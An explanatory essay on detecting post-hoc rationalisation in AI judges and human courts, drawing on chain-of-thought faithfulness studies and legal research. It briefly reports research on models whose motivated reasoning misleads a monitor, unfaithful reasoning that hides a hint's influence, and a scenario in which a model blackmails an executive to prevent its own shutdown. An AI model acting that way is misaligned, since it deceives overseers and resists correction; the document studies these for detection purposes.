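The irrelevant detail is easier to isolate in another of Liu's cases, in which a student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia acts the same way in both, yet all five models rated her moral character higher when the iPad was broken, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People rated it 0.5 points higher. The increase was 1.4 points for ChatGPT 5 Thinking, which reasons before answering, and 0.9 for the Instant version. The Thinking version was therefore more affected by this detail,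 although it was less affected by the company's prestige.

Some cues had very little effect. Liu varied whether an expert witness on a defendant's mental state came from Yale or Ohio State, and asked models to rate the likelihood of a death sentence on a ten-point scale. For the four models that answered, average ratings differed by 0.1 to 0.6 points between the two versions, compared with 1.5 for people. But individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9 and varied more between identical runs than between universities, so with ten runs per version, an average difference of 0.6 could easily be chance.

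## Looking for signs in the written reasons

A single rationale reveals little, because a judge can usually find something true to say for either side. A large set of rationales from the same judge is more useful, because an investigator can check whether the judge applies the same standard every time. For example, if an AI judge praises an answer as concise when it wins but faults the same answer as thin when it loses, its standard has changed with its verdict. Sometimes only the weight given to a criterion changes, as when a judge treats brevity as decisive whenever the shorter answer wins but doesn't mention it whenever the longer one does.

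### The techniques court judges use

The federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, although these affected their decisions. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied what judges write instead. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, they first reproduced the earlier finding that factors outside the law can influence decisions. They then examined how the judges justified their decisions, and found that the judges interpreted legal standards and concepts strategically, finessed the question of whether a law applied, inferred or denied causation and foreseeability, and drew different conclusions from the facts.

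These techniques can support opposite rulings in the same case. Suppose a customer slips on a wet shop floor and sues. A court that favours the customer can hold that reasonable care requires a warning sign, that the wet floor caused the fall, and that anyone could have foreseen it. A court that favours the shop can hold that mopping promptly was reasonable care, that the customer's worn shoes caused the fall, and that nobody could have foreseen such shoes. Both opinions could be competent, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell whether sympathy produced it.

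Randomly varying the customer's personality, as Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant's, avoids this problem. If 70 percent of judges call the fall foreseeable when the customer is likeable but only 40 percent do when the customer is unpleasant, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, then the customer's personality changed the finding on foreseeability. The comparison can reveal this effect even if no individual opinion contains a mistake.

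Liu and Li's list also suggests looking for signs in concepts with flexible meanings. Engel cites an experiment by Girvan in which legal training reduced the effect of stereotypes only when the law consisted of simple rules rather than standards that call for judgment. An AI judge's criteria also range from simple rules, such as "the final sum is correct", to standards such as "clear" and "insightful", which leave far more room for a shift in meaning.

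A judge whose standard shifts may still be sincere. The students in the Quest experiments came to see the internet as more like a newspaper, apparently without noticing the change. Omissions don't always hide something improper either. Engel mentions another experiment, by Liu, Klöhn and colleagues, in which judges took precedent into account where procedural rules forbade it. Caring about precedent is respectable, but a judge who isn't allowed to rely on it has good reason to leave it out of the opinion.

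### Whether interpretive rules follow politics

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't give the same case to two groups of judges, so they look for shifting standards in published opinions. Many of these studies examine the canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. The rule of lenity, for example, tells courts to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Defenders say the canons constrain judges, while critics say there are enough canons to support almost any reading.

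Brudney and Ditslear (2005), in *Canons of Construction and the Elusive Quest for Neutral Reasoning*, analysed more than 600 US Supreme Court cases on workplace law, where the result usually favours either the employee or the employer. It isn't enough to show that conservative justices cite canons in opinions that favour employers. They may decide for employers more often in general, or the canons may really point that way. The useful comparison is between justices of different politics who reach the same result. A simplified regression for it looks like this:

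$$\log\frac{P(\text{canon})}{1-P(\text{canon})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 C + \beta_3\,(E \times C) + \text{controls}$$

Here *E* is 1 if the opinion favours the employer, and *C* is 1 if its author is conservative. The left side is the log-odds that the opinion relies on a canon. Suppose all justices rely on canons in 40 percent of their opinions for employers and 20 percent of those for employees. Then β₁ is about 1 and β₃ is zero. Both conservatives and liberals rely on canons more often in opinions for employers, and by the same amount, as we'd expect if the canons were influencing the results. Suppose instead that conservatives keep those rates and liberals have the reverse, 20 percent for employers and 40 percent for employees. Then β₃ is about 2, because each side relies on canons more often when reaching the result it tends to prefer.

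The controls matter because cases differ. Brudney and Ditslear also broke their data down by period, subject, justice and whether the decision was closely contested. In a later comparison of tax and workplace cases from 1969 to 2008, they found that the justices relied on legislative history (the record of how Congress made a law) for importantly different reasons in the two fields. If conservatives wrote more of the tax opinions, a regression that didn't control for field could make a difference between the fields look like one between ideologies.

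Brudney and Ditslear concluded that their results cast serious doubt on whether the canons are consistent or impartial guides. They also identified an important subset of cases in which the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Rehnquist used canons to help undermine what Congress had demonstrably wanted. They based these conclusions on close readings of selected opinions as well as on regressions, which is sensible because a regression can't show whether a canon was a pretext in any particular case.

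The later evidence is less damning. Krishnakumar (2017), in *Reconsidering Substantive Canons*, studied 296 cases from the Court under Chief Justice Roberts. She looked at substantive canons, which favour particular policies or values, and argued that much of the conventional criticism of them is wrong or at least overstated. The two studies cover different periods, subjects and sets of canons, so both may be right.

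One experiment on judges' politics is also reassuring. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) tested 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups were culturally polarised on issues such as climate change and marijuana. According to Engel, the judges' attitudes on such issues did not affect their decisions, but the public's did. Professional training may therefore prevent some influences, such as politics, from shifting a standard, even if it does not prevent others, such as sympathy, from doing so.

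### Asking a model the reverse question

A language model can judge the same case twice with no memory of the first time. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* to catch models that argue for incompatible answers. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the answer is no, which the model gave in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of those 198, it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern.

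They then asked whether the Salar is south of the river. By the same reasoning, the answer should be yes, but the model again answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time on the grounds that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. A reader might accept either argument alone, but together they show that the model applied a geographical standard when it supported "no" and dropped that standard when it supported "yes".

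The full study used 4,834 pairs of questions on matters such as places and the release dates of films. Fifteen models answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" by at least 5 percentage points on that whole type of question.
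- The version it got wrong was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

The last two conditions help to distinguish a general tendency towards one answer from ignorance about a particular film or river. On this account, the form of the question influenced the answers, even though nobody had inserted a cue.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
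| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04 |

GPT-4o-mini's rate corresponds to about 650 unfaithful pairs. It stayed between 12.7 and 13.7 percent at three temperatures, so it doesn't depend on how randomly the model chooses its words. The two models with the lowest rates had only 7 and 2 unfaithful pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the pairs, nearly 100, are still ambiguous after filtering. An ambiguous pair won't necessarily be counted as unfaithful, but with counts this small, a few of them could change the ranking.

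Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithfulness rate of 0.04 percent is also low partly because the model sometimes gave no clear answer. With the short thinking budget used for that figure, it failed to give a clear yes or no at least once on 27 percent of the questions. With the longest budget, this fell to 6.5 percent, and the unfaithfulness rate rose slightly. In some cases the model used the extra space to invent reasons for an answer. So a judge that is allowed to say "I can't tell" has less need to rationalise.

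These rates describe only the models tested, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. Later models won't necessarily have lower rates, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was about four times that of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

Some of the contradictions might be innocent, because rewording a question could change which facts a model recalls, and its answer could then follow from those facts. In the median model, 52 percent of the unfaithful pairs differed in their facts but not their argument, for example by giving two release dates for one film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect motivated selection here too, because the model often had the correct fact in one version and a wrong one in the other. That is plausible but not conclusive. In another 18 percent, only the argument changed, as with the river, and differences in recall can't explain those.

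### A reversal test for AI judges

The same idea works for a model that grades answers. If B is better than A, it should still be better when the order of the answers changes, and A should be the worse one. A practical version has four steps:

1. Show the judge each pair in both orders. In each order, ask which answer is better overall and, separately, which is worse overall. Run every prompt at least ten times and allow "equal" as a verdict.
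2. Pick out the pairs with contradictory verdicts, such as those where the judge usually prefers whichever answer comes first, or names B as both the better and the worse.
3. Delete the sentence that announces the verdict from each rationale. Then have someone who doesn't know the verdict record which criteria the rationale uses, which answer each one favours, and how much it counts.
4. Compare these records between the runs that A won and the runs that B won.

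The word "overall" matters in the first step. Without it, a judge could reasonably find that B has both the best idea and the worst mistake, and then name B both times because it looked for strengths when asked which was better and for faults when asked which was worse.

Suppose that A is a long answer and B a short one. The judge picks A in 17 of 20 runs when A comes first and in 5 of 20 when B does, so the answer shown first usually wins. The judge calls A thorough in 19 of the 22 rationales where A wins, and padded in 15 of the 18 where B wins. The text of A is identical in all 40 runs, so the judge's view of its length changes with the verdict. This is stronger evidence of conclusion-first reasoning than a change in the weight given to length, such as mentioning it only when B wins, because "thorough" and "padded" are close to contradictory descriptions of the same text.

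The comparison has to hold the answers fixed and let the verdict vary, as the reversals do. Counting how often the criteria in a rationale favour the winner, across all past verdicts, would make an honest judge look guilty of conclusion-first reasoning. An honest judge chooses B *because* the weightiest criterion favours B, so the decisive criteria will nearly always favour the winner.

Even then, the counts don't show whether the complaint about length led to the choice of B or was added afterwards. Finding out requires changing the reasoning itself.

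Arcuschin and colleagues also note that subjective questions are harder to check than factual ones, because several valid arguments may exist. If a model gives a wrong release date, a reader can look it up. But a judge that calls one story "restrained" and another "flat" may never say anything provably false, so the reversal test will miss shifts that a factual test would catch.

### How well a second model can read for rationalisation

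Reading thousands of rationales takes a long time, and an obvious shortcut is to have another model do it. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested part of models' ability to do this. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a language model replace one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical version. They then asked three models to judge a single step given the steps before it and, in a separate task, to find the bad step in a whole solution. They also tested the models on the original solutions to count false alarms.

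| Reading model | Single step: bad ones caught (%) | Single step: sound ones flagged (%) | Whole solution: damaged ones flagged (%) | Whole solution: exact step found (%) | Whole solution: sound ones flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The false alarms make the high detection rates much less useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain a bad step, and o4-mini checks each one as a whole. At the rates in the table, it flags about 94 of the 100 bad solutions and 364 of the 900 good ones, so only about one in five flagged solutions contains a bad step. Checking one step at a time helps because the false-alarm rate per step is lower, although a long solution has more steps that could trigger a false alarm.

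Missing steps were harder to detect. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70 percent of the middle steps, the three models gave the remaining text average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. The reference score, from GPT-4.1 with access to the full solution, was 2.2. A rationale that jumps from a few remarks to a verdict may therefore pass as complete.

AI judges' rationales are probably harder to check than these solutions. The bad steps o4-mini caught contained far more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed, and a rationale comparing two essays contains hardly any.

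Models can sometimes identify their own bad steps. In a second experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number *n* for which a certain equation has solutions. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The final answer was correct, but the text contained no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model classed the step as invalid. An AI judge does the equivalent when it writes that it verified the calculations in both answers but shows no calculation. Rationales like this are easy to search for.

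Reasoning can also be slanted without containing logical errors. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced slanted reasoning on purpose. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, to train the small model Llama 3 8B towards behaviour such as complying with harmful requests or preferring an immediate gain to a larger later one. They then gave it written principles requiring the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to fit what it had learned. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would make people angry and so help to combat racism.

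Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model, rated this reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples. The two scores matched exactly in 27 and were within one point in 46. This is good agreement, but only one person checked the ratings, and the examples came from one of the five training settings.

The more worrying result came from using Llama 3 8B itself, without the extra training, to check whether answers followed the principles. In some cases, it correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. These cases became more common during training in all five settings. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases at any stage of training.

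Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once. Their main prompt also asked the model which response it thought correct before it worked through the principles, which could easily lead it to justify that choice. When they removed that request, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. The larger monitor was also given the principles and could detect that the answer broke them, an advantage it would often lack when monitoring an AI judge. A judge that picks the expert's answer from two nearly equal ones breaks no visible rule, so I expect a model reading its reasons to miss more of these cases.

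The experiment suggests a simple precaution: have the reading model assess the verdict before it sees the rationale, and again afterwards. If the rationale changes its assessment, a person can check the claim responsible against the two answers. Sometimes the claim will correctly identify an error that the reading model had overlooked, in which case the rationale has been useful. Howe and Carroll also suggest monitoring a model's activations. Such a monitor may be harder to mislead than one that only reads text.

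### Valid reasons and faithful reasons

Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to describe the argument itself, meaning whether each step follows and whether any are missing. The word can also describe whether a rationale reflects what determined the verdict, which is a fact about the judge. A rationale can be faithful in one sense but not the other.

Suppose a judge picks B because of the expert label but writes that A contains an arithmetic error, which it does. The rationale is true, relevant and valid, so any reader would approve it. But the judge would still pick B if someone corrected the arithmetic, so the rationale is unfaithful. Another judge compares the two explanations of the seasons and writes, "A says the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, but the Sun is very large, so A is wrong." This is a terrible argument, but if replacing the claim about distance would change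 the verdict, the judge has correctly identified what the verdict depended on.

Howe and Carroll point out that reasoning can also be both faithful and motivated. A judge might really have read B's omissions as concision and A's as gaps, and reported exactly that. The rationale would then accurately describe a biased comparison, and more honest reporting wouldn't improve the verdict.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning can be faithful even if it is written after the conclusion is settled, and unfaithful even if it is written before. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that conclusion-first reasoning and unfaithful reasoning occur on different questions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when they already leaned strongly towards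 one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the initial leaning was weak. For an AI judge, this would make the reasons given on close pairs more suspect.

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a language model then generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text. The model may produce a sound legal argument, but it had no part in the initial decision and has no record of what led the judge to it. Liu and Li worry that a well-written case for a judge's own view will entrench the judge's errors, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

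Rationales could help to test a reading model if it is known whether the verdict came first. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that reasoning a model writes with the answer in view is anchored to that answer and differs statistically from reasoning written without it. An investigator could therefore collect rationales from an AI judge, dictating the verdict in half of them, and measure how often the reading model can tell which is which. If it can't, it has little chance with real cases. Even if it can, it may have learned only to recognize rationales for dictated verdicts, which may differ from rationales for verdicts that the judge settled on by itself.

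## Cutting short, altering and resampling the reasoning

If a judge writes its reasons before its verdict, an investigator who can edit the reasons can check whether the verdict changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues) introduced three such tests: forcing a verdict before the reasoning is complete, inserting an error, and rewording or replacing the text. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth, in which the model rewrites its reasoning many times from a chosen sentence onwards.

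### Forcing a verdict early

To force a verdict, the investigator cuts off a finished rationale and adds a line such as "The better answer is". Repeating this at several points, over many pairs of answers, shows how often the forced verdict already matches the verdict the judge gave after its full reasoning. Suppose two judges produce these figures:

| Share of the rationale the judge has written | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
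|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: forced verdict matches the final one (%) | 82 | 84 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| Judge 2: forced verdict matches the final one (%) | 52 | 60 | 74 | 90 | 100 |

The area between each judge's curve and full agreement sums up the row in one number. If *d* is the shortfall from 100 at each point, then joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{d_0}{2} + d_{25} + d_{50} + d_{75} + \tfrac{d_{100}}{2}\right).$$

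The area is ¼(9 + 16 + 12 + 5 + 0) = 10.5 percent for Judge 1 and ¼(24 + 40 + 26 + 10 + 0) = 25 percent for Judge 2. A larger area means the verdicts stayed undecided for longer.

Judge 1 reaches the same verdict without writing anything in 82 percent of cases, so most of its written reasons probably made no difference. It may still depend heavily on its reasoning when the answers are close. A forced verdict on a toss-up matches the final one half the time by luck, so we would also see 82 percent if 64 of every 100 pairs were settled from the start and the other 36 were toss-ups (64 + 18 = 82). The whole shortfall would then come from those 36 pairs, and the area for them alone would be 10.5 / 0.36, or about 29 percent, which is more than Judge 2's overall figure. An investigator should draw separate curves for close and lopsided pairs before calling either judge a rationaliser.

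Judge 2 starts at 52 percent, barely above chance, so it reached very few of its verdicts before writing its rationales. This is good evidence against conclusion-first reasoning, but not evidence that Judge 2 decides on the merits, because an expert label could have influenced every step. The reasoning may also be unreliable. If two complete runs on the same pair agree only 55 percent of the time, the rationale determines the verdict, but chance largely determines the rationale. Repeated runs, as in the label test, would reveal this.

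The judge also has to answer immediately after the cut. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if a model running without randomness is allowed to continue from its own cut-off text, it will write the same remaining text and reach the same answer, so agreement in that version of the test is guaranteed.

In the 2023 experiments, Lanham and colleagues gave a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training) eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. The area ranged from 2 percent on easy school science questions to 44 percent on algebra word problems, so the same model could depend on its reasoning in one task and hardly at all in another. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, more often than those of the large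 one. This fits the idea that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it, so a high match rate may reflect skill at the task. Current models are far more capable, so the same questions would probably give smaller areas today.

An easier substitute for the zero-percent condition is to ask the judge for a verdict without reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent without reasons. On hard comparisons, however, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few stronger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. This suggests that writing reasons affects some judges' verdicts more than others'. But a judge can be equally consistent with and without reasons and still reach different verdicts, so the investigator should compare the verdicts themselves.

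In a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried forced verdicts on a task closer to judging. They had a small reasoning model decide 92 invented criminal cases, inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of its reasoning, and measured how strongly it favoured "innocent" over "guilty". In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in the apartment of a man who said it was all for his own use. The model shifted sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia, then back after the next sentence, which gave the man's explanation. In some cases, the model changed sides late in its reasoning.

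Swings like these could mean that the model was weighing the evidence, or that a forced verdict tends to follow whichever sentence came last. Reordering the sentences would help distinguish these explanations, because a careful judge should lean roughly the same way whatever order the evidence comes in.

### Inserting errors and changing the wording

An investigator can test whether a judge's answer depends on its written reasoning by replacing one sentence with a false version and letting the judge continue from there. In one of the original questions, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent. When Lanham and colleagues changed the 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent, so its answer clearly depended on the text. Across the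 eight sets of questions, the areas for inserted errors ranged from 7 to 52 percent, and the sets ranked in nearly the same order as they did with forced answers.

For an AI judge comparing the two explanations of the seasons, the investigator might change "A blames the Earth's distance from the Sun" to "B blames the Earth's distance from the Sun" in the judge's reasoning. If the judge switches from B to A, the sentence affected its verdict. If it still prefers B, it may have ignored its own reasoning, or it may have relied on the two answers, which are still in the prompt, instead of the false sentence.

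Models can correct errors in their reasoning without saying so. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of several models on school mathematics problems. The DeepSeek-R1 models gave the correct final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases even though their reasoning still ended in the wrong result. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 percent. The small model Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43 percent of cases and silently in 20 percent.

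The models may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the original question, so that the models had only the damaged reasoning, and the models still made silent repairs. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the reasoning, since it may have found the mistake while reading it.

The same experiments suggest that inserted errors are a poor substitute for the model's own errors. When the R1 models' unaltered reasoning on these problems ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right only about 7 to 11 percent of the time. Part of this gap must come from difficulty, because the problems a model gets wrong by itself are harder for it. But inserted mistakes may also look more out of place to the model than its own do.

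Rewording the reasoning tests whether its exact phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. In the 2023 experiments, a second model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, and the first model continued from the paraphrase. Its accuracy hardly changed. The experiments also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether the extra text helped merely by giving the model more room to compute. The dots didn't improve accuracy. So where reasoning helped that model, it seems to have helped through the ordinary meaning of the words.

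Testing a judge calls for a further variant, in which the investigator rewords a criticism in two ways. The first edit paraphrases "A is padded" faithfully, which should not change the verdict. The second replaces it with "A is 400 words long", which keeps the fact but removes the criticism. If only the second edit changes the verdict, the verdict depended on how the judge described A's length. The investigator can then check whether moving the expert label changes that description.

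### Resampling from a sentence onwards

Suppose the fourth sentence of a rationale is "A contradicts itself in its second paragraph". To resample, the investigator keeps the first three sentences and collects 100 continuations in which the judge's next sentence says something different. The investigator also collects 100 continuations that start after the original fourth sentence. If B wins 90 of the runs with the sentence and 55 without it, the sentence raised B's chance of winning by 35 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

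Bogdan and colleagues measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also works when there are many possible answers. With *p* for the verdicts when the sentence is present and *p′* for the verdicts when it is absent,

$$D = \sum_v p'(v)\,\ln\frac{p'(v)}{p(v)} = 0.55\,\ln\frac{0.55}{0.90} + 0.45\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.10} \approx 0.41.$$

A sentence with no effect scores zero. For a choice between A and B, the difference in points is easier to read and also has a direction.

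The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forced answers showed none of this improvement, because the model had chosen the right method but had not yet done the calculation, so it answered wrongly when made to answer at once.

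Across all ten problems, calculations looked most important under forced answers, while plans and second thoughts looked most important under resampling. A judge's rationale could contain a similar turning point. A sentence like "I should check whether the main claims are true" may decide the verdict three sentences later, even though forcing a verdict right after it would show no change. When JeaniceK and colleagues resampled the reasoning on their 18 most ambiguous criminal cases, using a larger model, sentences recalling facts mattered most. If that holds more widely, which facts the judge mentions deserves more scrutiny than the paragraph that weighs them.

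Resampling also avoids a weakness of handwritten edits, which are unlike anything the model would have written at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model working as an office assistant could try to prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an executive. They inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs, had effects close to zero. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So a handwritten edit may fail to change a verdict even when the verdict depends on the reasoning.

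Removing a sentence may not remove its point, because a judge that loses its sentence about the contradiction in A may say the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the divergence by only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a difference of 2 to 4 percentage points for a two-way choice near an even split. The model seems to have given these reasons without needing them for its decision.

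Independent reasons are harder to test. Suppose the judge finds both a contradiction and a factual error in A, and either would be enough for it to prefer B. Removing either one alone leaves the verdict unchanged, so an investigator who stopped there would conclude that neither mattered. Only removing both reveals the dependence. With three reasons there are seven combinations to remove, and with ten there are 1,023. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle such cases.

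Resampling can also show how a cue affects an answer through reasoning that never mentions the cue. Macar and colleagues added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions, always in favour of a wrong option. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often in the hinted runs.

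We would expect this if the hint biased many small choices during the reasoning. It fits less well with the model fixing its answer early and then inventing reasons, but doesn't rule that out, since text written to defend an answer could also persuade a reader gradually. Hints like these usually don't change a model's answer, so the 40 questions are the ones where the model was susceptible.

A related study used job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. Interview decisions differed between candidates with stereotypically Black female names and those with stereotypically White male names. On average, 77.5 percent of that difference was associated with which kinds of sentences appeared in the reasoning. This figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the copied sentences.

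### What follows the commitment point

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the commitment point with probabilities. After each sentence they ended the reasoning, forced an answer, and recorded the probability *p* that the model assigned to its favourite answer. They then looked for the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

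This is defined differently from the first step after which the forced verdict never changes. The two nearly coincide in their data because the probability stayed high after the jump and almost all later forced answers matched the final one.

They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually produced most of the change. The jump came after 43 to 68 percent of that model's reasoning, but after only 13 to 23 percent of Gemma 4's. The remaining text contained plenty of hedging and rechecking, but none of it changed the probability much.

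To check whether the text after the commitment point mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before or after that point. With a fifth of the numbers wrong, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when the errors came before the point and in 95 percent when they came after. With half of them wrong, it kept its answer in 27 and 72 percent of runs, respectively.

The last figure means that errors in the supposedly redundant text still changed 28 percent of the answers. The model may have copied a corrupted result from its closing lines, but that would be one way for the later text to influence the answer. The rechecks might also have changed the answer if they had found a mistake.

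Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the commitment point and stopped the models there, which cut the reasoning by up to 55 percent, though their conclusion gives 35 percent. Stopping earlier loses more accuracy. On one mathematics test, gpt-oss-20b kept 98 percent of its full accuracy when its reasoning was cut by 26 percent, and 89 percent when it was cut by 39 percent. They excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, where the verdict would have been settled from the start, so the typical commitment point in ordinary use is probably earlier than these figures suggest. There is less reason to expect a single sharp jump in judging, because comparing two essays doesn't involve a calculation that produces the answer at a particular step.

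Zhang and colleagues asked a small model simple arithmetic questions and found that its preference for "yes" or "no" stabilised 17 to 31 tokens (short pieces of text) before the verdict was visible. This preference predicted the model's eventual answer, even when that answer was false.

### When forcing reasons first makes verdicts worse

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that starts from a blank output and fills in the positions in any order. Its verdict can therefore settle before its reasons, even when the reasons come first in the text. The model was given evidence on 500 factual claims and asked to label each one true or false with a short justification. It settled the verdict within the first few steps, whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the justification first.

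Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had written a set share of its output. Accuracy was 86.2 percent with no delay and 86.6 percent with a 25 percent delay, but the 25 percent delay tested little because the first quarter of the output was mostly formatting. Accuracy fell to 79.2 percent with a 50 percent delay and to 71.9 percent with a 90 percent delay. The model often had the right verdict early and abandoned it as errors accumulated in its justification.

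LLaDA-8B reached its verdict early, but "conclusion-first" does not fully describe it, because its own reasons were often bad and better ones easily changed the verdict. When Devasier supplied justifications written by people, accuracy rose to 97.1 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for flawed justifications that the model had produced around a false verdict. The gap understates how much the verdict depended on the justification, because 44 percent of the flawed justifications argued for the correct answer.

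This was one small model limited to about 48 tokens of justification, so the drop may not carry over to judges that reason at length. But something similar might happen in ordinary judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) suggests that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weaker judge's verdict, which might explain why training results were better when the verdict came first. Making a verdict depend on the reasons improves it only if the reasons are better than the judge's first impression.

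### Votes that change while the opinion is being written

US Supreme Court justices give a natural version of the forced verdict. After hearing the arguments, they vote in a private conference. One of them then drafts an opinion for the majority, and any justice can switch sides until the Court announces its decision. If writing and reading the reasons affects their judgment, some votes should change between the conference and the announcement.

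Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, analysed how US Supreme Court justices switched votes between conference and the final decision from 1969 to 1985. They attributed the switches mainly to strategic considerations about policy, and uncertainty about the case explained only a limited number. The conference vote isn't a reliable record of a justice's initial view either, because Chief Justice Burger had a reputation for voting strategically in conference to keep control over who wrote the opinion. A changed vote is therefore weaker evidence that reasoning affected the decision than a changed forced verdict would be in an AI judge.

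A few switches are easier to interpret. In 1992 Justice Anthony Kennedy was drafting a majority opinion in *Lee v. Weisman* that would have allowed clergy-led prayers at school graduations. According to Walsh (2004), he then told a colleague that "my draft looked quite wrong" and that he had rewritten it for the other side. Education Week's *Change of Heart* (2004) reports that Kennedy wrote the majority opinion in the Court's 5–4 ruling against the prayers. A memo from the time documents this example of an opinion that "won't write". Kennedy's colleagues may also have influenced him during those months, and one case can't show how often drafting changes a vote.

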